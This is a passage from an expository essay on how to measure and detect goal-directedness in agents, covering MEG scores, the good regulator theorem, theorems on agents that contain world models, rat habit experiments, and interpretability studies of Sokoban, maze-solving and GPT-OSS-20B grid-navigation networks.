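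If the target set were the four cells nearest the corner, 1,064 sequences would succeed and the same run would score only 4.1. Enlarging the target set raises a policy's count of arrivals but lowers its MEG score. MEG therefore has the advantage of correcting for easy targets without a separate baseline.

MEG does not replace perturbations, however. Suppose the tester pushes the policies one cell left after their fourth move and allows nine moves instead of eight. The script stops after its eighth move, one cell short of the corner, so its MEG for reaching the corner falls almost to zero. The other two use the ninth move to get there and still score well. If the tester moves the goal to the centre, only the goal reader still scores well for reaching it. MEG can reveal these differences only if the tester includes such runs. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that two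 almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start takes them to different places.

The comparison between agents and devices can reverse its verdict when a policy repeats the same run. In a simplified version, the possible goals are the four corners, and the device rules depend only on the last move and whether there is a wall ahead. If a policy starts facing right and goes right and then up, one run favours an agent by about 5 to 1, but ten identical runs favour a device by about 18,000 to 1. The goal does not determine whether to go right or up first, so under the agent hypothesis it is a coincidence that the policy makes the same choice every time. A device rule can predict that choice by including "keep going right until you reach a wall".

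The goal reader is classified the same way as the script on these runs, although it would find the goal anywhere on the grid. A person who always took the same route to work would also begin to look like a device. Moving the goal between runs would help distinguish the goal reader from the script, because the device rules do not use the goal's position.

These measures also disagree about the marble. A marble in honey has a high MEG if the tester treats its direction as a decision, because it always moves towards the bottom. On the row of three cells, the policy that goes to the middle and stays there has a G of 4, the highest possible. Orseau and colleagues' method should exclude a marble in an ordinary bowl, because physics predicts how it swings past the bottom and the goal does not. Kenton and colleagues' criterion also excludes it, because a marble never changes how it responds to a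 slope.

| Test or measure | Marble | Blind script | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Push off course | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| MEG without a push | High | High | High |
| Agent or device | Device | Device after repeated runs | Device after repeated runs |
| Ratio G | High | Needs a state that includes the number of moves made | High |
| Changed effects of actions | Fails | Fails | Fails |

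The commenter on the forum post argued that if several formulas for an idea seem equally plausible but disagree, at least one of them is wrong. These measures disagree partly because they compare the system with different things. MEG compares it with chance, Orseau and colleagues with a simple rule, and Kenton and colleagues with what the same system would do in a world that worked differently. Neither MEG nor G alone reliably excludes marbles, and Kenton and colleagues' criterion excludes thermostats when applied to the finished device.

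### Is the score a fact about the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every policy is equally good at finding it, and wandering looks the same as searching. MEG is zero in this case, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that no behaviour could score higher.

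The best reply is that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, and that a tester can get more evidence by putting cheese in the maze. A tester can't do the same for Scheffler's explorers, because nobody can put El Dorado in the jungle to see whether they go to it.

Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse ends up in whichever way it goes. The MEG is zero because every policy has the same average utility. The proof about goals a system cannot affect requires only this, although Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that it clearly covers this case, because the mouse does affect its own path. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' comparison between a system's performance and its ability might also handle such cases, but it would not give a score here, because performance,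 ability and chance are all equal and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Their objection about coarse and fine goals is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. A tester can separate any two of these goals by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. In practice, a tester needs to make only the distinctions that matter for the question at hand, and someone trying to keep mice out of a kitchen does not need to know which cheese they prefer.

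They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A tester can avoid this by fixing one mouse's policy and treating that mouse as part of the environment. This works for a trained policy that no longer changes, but not for two mice that keep learning from each other.

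Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This resembles the projectivism Okasha was prepared to accept. It is partly right, because every score here depends on a choice of variables, goals and competing explanations. But a result can depend on such choices and still be objective. A train's speed depends on whether you measure it from the platform or from another train, yet everyone who measures from the platform should get the same answer. Similarly, everyone who uses the same grid, target and eight moves will get 6.8 for the lookup table.

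They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear. They propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations and observing how the agents' behaviour changes under different constraints, including whether it persists, without first deciding what goals the agents have. This is close to a convergence test, and it does not avoid the problem of choice, because someone still has to decide which constraints to vary and which differences in behaviour count.

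## What convergence shows about the inside of a policy

On the five-by-five grid, the blind script, the lookup table and the goal reader all reached the corner from every start. Only the goal reader used the goal's position, and none of them predicted where its moves would lead before making them. So reliable convergence in a simple world doesn't require a stored goal, a model of the world, or planning. It might require some of these in a harder world.

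A stored goal, a model of the world and planning are also separate from each other. A weather program has a model of the world but no goal, while a thermostat stores a goal in its dial setting but predicts nothing. Planning combines a goal with a model, because a system that plans compares the likely results of different actions before it acts.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known argument that control requires a model comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their theorem is much weaker than the paper's title.

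Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that makes a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The regulator is successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the entropy H(Z). According to the theorem, the simplest successful regulator always makes the same response to the same state, so there is a mapping h from S to R. A regulator with such a mapping counts as a model of the system.

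To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make Z more predictable, so this regulator is not as successful as possible. A maximally successful regulator can therefore choose at random only between responses that have the same outcome. This randomness doesn't improve regulation, and removing it leaves one response for each state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator with needless randomness can be just as successful without being a model.

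The blind script shows how little "model" means here. Let S be the starting cell, R the sequence of eight moves and Z the final cell. The script always ends in the corner, so the entropy H(Z) is zero, the lowest possible value. The script therefore counts as a model of the grid, even though h assigns the same response to all 25 cells. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also objects that the mapping can be constant. The outcome doesn't have to be good either. By this measure, a boiler that holds a house at exactly 5 degrees regulates it as successfully as one that holds it at 20.

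*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* restates the result more carefully. An optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first works out the system's state and then responds to it, but it need not do this internally. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise argues that the definition of a model is so broad that it covers systems that do not use one.

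Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a version that applies more widely. Their regulator only has to keep itself and its surroundings within an acceptable set of states, provided they start in a suitable state. An observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them when its sensors change. But the observer supplies these beliefs, and they can be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret a doorstop that keeps a door open as believing only that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop can hold it.

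Correcting for a disturbance before it causes an error is better evidence of a model. Conant and Ashby give an example, though they use it for another purpose. A cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But if an experimenter blows icy air past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because the skin senses the cold and the correction starts early. An ordinary thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed. Something in the cow must connect cold air with cooler blood, though that connection could be an inherited reflex.

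### Good decisions in a changed world

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes nearly optimal decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others and how strongly, so an agent can use it to predict what happens when somebody interferes with them.

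The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. For example, suppose a doctor treats a patient only if the chance of a certain disease is above 50 per cent. The doctor normally leaves patients untreated, which tells an observer only that the disease rate, p, is below 50 per cent. Now the doctor hears that a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients have been given the disease. The chance that a patient has it is

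q + (1 − q)p

If the doctor starts treating patients when q passes 0.375, then p must be 0.2. We can recover the rest of the model, including which variables cause which, by asking similar questions about other variables. A doctor who knew only that fever and infection occur together could not say whether a drug that removes the fever also cures the infection.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

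- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward.
- The best decision must depend on what the environment is like.
- The agent must do well after every "local" change, which alters one variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. This includes changes to variables it cannot observe.
- The agent knows which change has happened, and the observer knows what the agent is rewarded for.

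If the decisions are perfect, the observer can recover the exact causal model of everything that influences the reward, except in rare, finely tuned environments. If the decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

The condition about the agent's decision excludes nearly every test of trained agents described so far, because a robot that moves through a flat changes its own situation. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. Even then, a robot arm that copes with new camera angles and lighting would fall far short of the third condition.

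### Agents that can reach many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that act on their surroundings and receive a goal as an input. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then pick up a cup", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals it contains.

Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

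√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, a perfect agent at depth 51 reveals P to within 0.1, and one at depth 201 reveals it to within 0.05. An agent at depth 201 that succeeds a quarter as often as a perfect agent still reveals P to within 0.1.

The observer again looks for a switch. Suppose a robot can climb a certain step on some fraction of its attempts. The observer lets it choose between two goals. It can turn left and then climb the step at most k times in 100 attempts, or turn right and then climb it more than k times in 100 attempts. A capable robot turns right when k is small and left when k is large. If it switches at about k = 70, it climbs the step on about 70 per cent of attempts.

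This proof assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. Its proof for agents that act at random requires δ to be below one half.

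Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions, in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate estimates. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

An agent does not need such a model if all its goals concern the next step. The theorem also gives no useful bound for goals of depth one. The theorem therefore does not cover the goal reader on the grid, because each of its goals was a single destination. It does not cover the CoinRun agent either, because nobody can give that agent a different goal.

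In the paper's title, "contain" means that an observer could work out the model from the policy's choices. A lookup table with the right move for every goal and every history would contain a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

A model of the world is also not a representation of a goal. A mouse that seeks cheese and one that avoids it could have the same accurate map of a maze. In the theorem, the observer chooses the goals and infers the model. Inferring the goal when the model is given is the task of inverse reinforcement learning.

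### Detours and habits

Simple mechanisms can achieve a lot in animals. Experiments by Tarsitano and Andrew in the 1990s suggest that *Portia* spiders use a visual rule to choose detours. A spider looks along horizontal lines that lead away from the prey and looks back when its gaze reaches a gap, so it tends to set off along an unbroken walkway.

A tester could try to distinguish this rule from planning by building a walkway that looks unbroken but has a section the spider cannot cross. If the spider got a good look at that section and still chose the walkway, that would support the rule. But the rule explains only how the spider chooses a route. An animal that continues towards prey it cannot see must retain some trace of where it is going, so it could choose its route by a simple rule and still have a stored goal.

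Psychologists have a more general test, which Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed with rats in the early 1980s. It asks whether an animal stops working for something that has lost its value:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, let the rat eat the pellets and then make it ill with an injection of lithium chloride, until it refuses them.
3. Put the rat back with the lever, deliver no pellets, and count how often it presses.

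A rat that presses the lever to get pellets should now press less. The last step withholds the pellets because the rat would otherwise learn then that pressing brings nasty food. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are nasty.

In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after this treatment. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as untreated rats, so their pressing had become a habit. Long practice may not do the same to people. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce habits this way had failed.

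A rat that presses a lever out of habit could still reach it from any corner of its cage, so changing the rat's starting place would not show whether it acts from habit or for the result. Moving the lever might not either, if the rat can see it. Devaluation changes only what the result is worth to the rat.

Van Seijen and colleagues adapted this idea for learning programs in 2020. In their test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), an agent first trains in a world with two end points, one of which gives a larger reward. The experimenters then cut that reward below the other one and let the agent experience only the area around the changed end point. Finally, they start it elsewhere. A learner that makes good use of a model should head for the other end point straight away. A learner without a model has to discover from each part of the world that its old route now leads to the smaller reward.

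In 2022 Wan and colleagues used an improved version to test PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn an explicit model of their world. Both adapted poorly, as a third such method, MuZero, had in the earlier work. One cause was that the programs kept training on experiences stored before the change. An agent can therefore have a model and still behave much like the rat with a habit.

LoCA tests a learning method, so it cannot show much about a finished policy that no longer changes. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can have agency only if its own activity changes how it processes information, which would rule out many such policies. Ashby's homeostat would probably meet this condition. The paper's classes are hard to apply, though, because it puts on/off thermostats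 in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats, usually another name for the same thing, in the next one.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can also look inside a policy. Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull the boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if the plans influence how it acts.

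Researchers studied an agent that pushes boxes onto targets by training probes, simple programs that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

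To check that the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the network's activity so that its plan followed the long route, and counted how often the agent solved the level by that route. For comparison, they made random edits of a similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent walked the long way | With random edits | Agent pushed the box the long way | With random edits |
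|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also forced worse plans on the network, which usually formed and followed a better plan once they stopped interfering. This is persistence after a mid-course perturbation of the plan rather than of the agent's position.

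At that stage they had found no sign that the network compared several complete plans and chose the best, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gave a more detailed account. The network has channels, which are sets of numbers laid out like the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means a box there will go in a particular direction. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

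Routes are held in 59 of the channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5 per cent. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

The network also differs from its training reward in how it treats route length. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, but the network's numbers along a route do not depend on the route's length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone who watched it play would correctly predict that it takes short routes, but might wrongly conclude that it compares their lengths.

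Whether this network stores a goal depends on what counts as storing. Some channels mark where the targets are, and plans start from those squares. But the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the connections that start and extend the routes, and there is no obvious setting that somebody could change to make the network push boxes into corners instead. The network's memory also has the same layout as the board, which probably makes plans of this kind easier to learn and to find.

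### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network of the maze mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese. They used a version that had trained with the cheese anywhere in a small region at the top right, and tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated.

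Predicting that the mouse would always go to the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. Taking three distances into account, including how far the cheese was from the corner, raised the accuracy to 82.4 per cent. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the walk. Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes the mouse's goal.

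About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent.

They could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited number, though this worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked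 better still, so other parts of the network must track it too.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as a representation of the mouse's goal that an experimenter can retarget. But the edit may have changed only where the cheese seemed to be, and not the goal itself. When the researchers copied in activity from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored the apparent cheese, just as it often ignored real cheese far from the corner. If so, the edit was more like moving a robot's dock to another room than like treating flatworms with octanol. An edit that made the mouse avoid cheese it could still locate would be a clearer change of goal.

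### A language model on a grid

The language model that collected useless keys is GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with publicly available weights. Arghal and colleagues tested it on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, ranging from open spaces to mazes. They used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid. A run ended in failure if it took more than one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route.

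The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. The researchers then rotated the grids by 90 degrees, reflected them, exchanged rows for columns, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changed the difficulty. None of their measures changed significantly. They may have missed small differences, but a policy that had only learned to head for one corner would have failed badly.

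The model also handled an intermediate goal, succeeding in every run where it needed a key to open a door. In the test with two equally short routes, it succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs with a useless key present and 75.5 per cent without it, so the key was only a weak distraction.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct a map of each grid from the model's internal activity. A small neural network probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe on 11 by 11 grids. The maps often marked several squares near the goal as the goal, and they missed many walls. Even on the largest grids, though, the best guesses for the goal and for the model's own position were off by less than two squares on average.

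An action that looks wrong on the real grid might be right on the model's own map. The researchers therefore compared its moves with the best moves on each:

| Grid size | Best move on the real grid | Best move on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
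| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the decoded map accounted for 57.9 per cent of the mistakes. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and sometimes two of them are equally good.

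A bigger problem is that the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, at every size. If the map captured the model's beliefs, it should have predicted the moves at least as well. The researchers suggest that choosing a single position for the goal discarded the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps matched more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, just as a larger target set makes chance success more likely.

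The probes found some signs of plans. A probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards. Signs of longer plans were faint. The best probe got the next five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the reasoning. The model may have stopped representing the whole grid once it had chosen a move.

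Unlike the Sokoban studies, this one did not establish that the model uses what the probes found. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different square. The swap affected the model's moves only when it covered every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the maps had no effect. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the decoded maps are weaker evidence of what guides the model than the plans in the Sokoban network, where editing the plans changed the agent's route.
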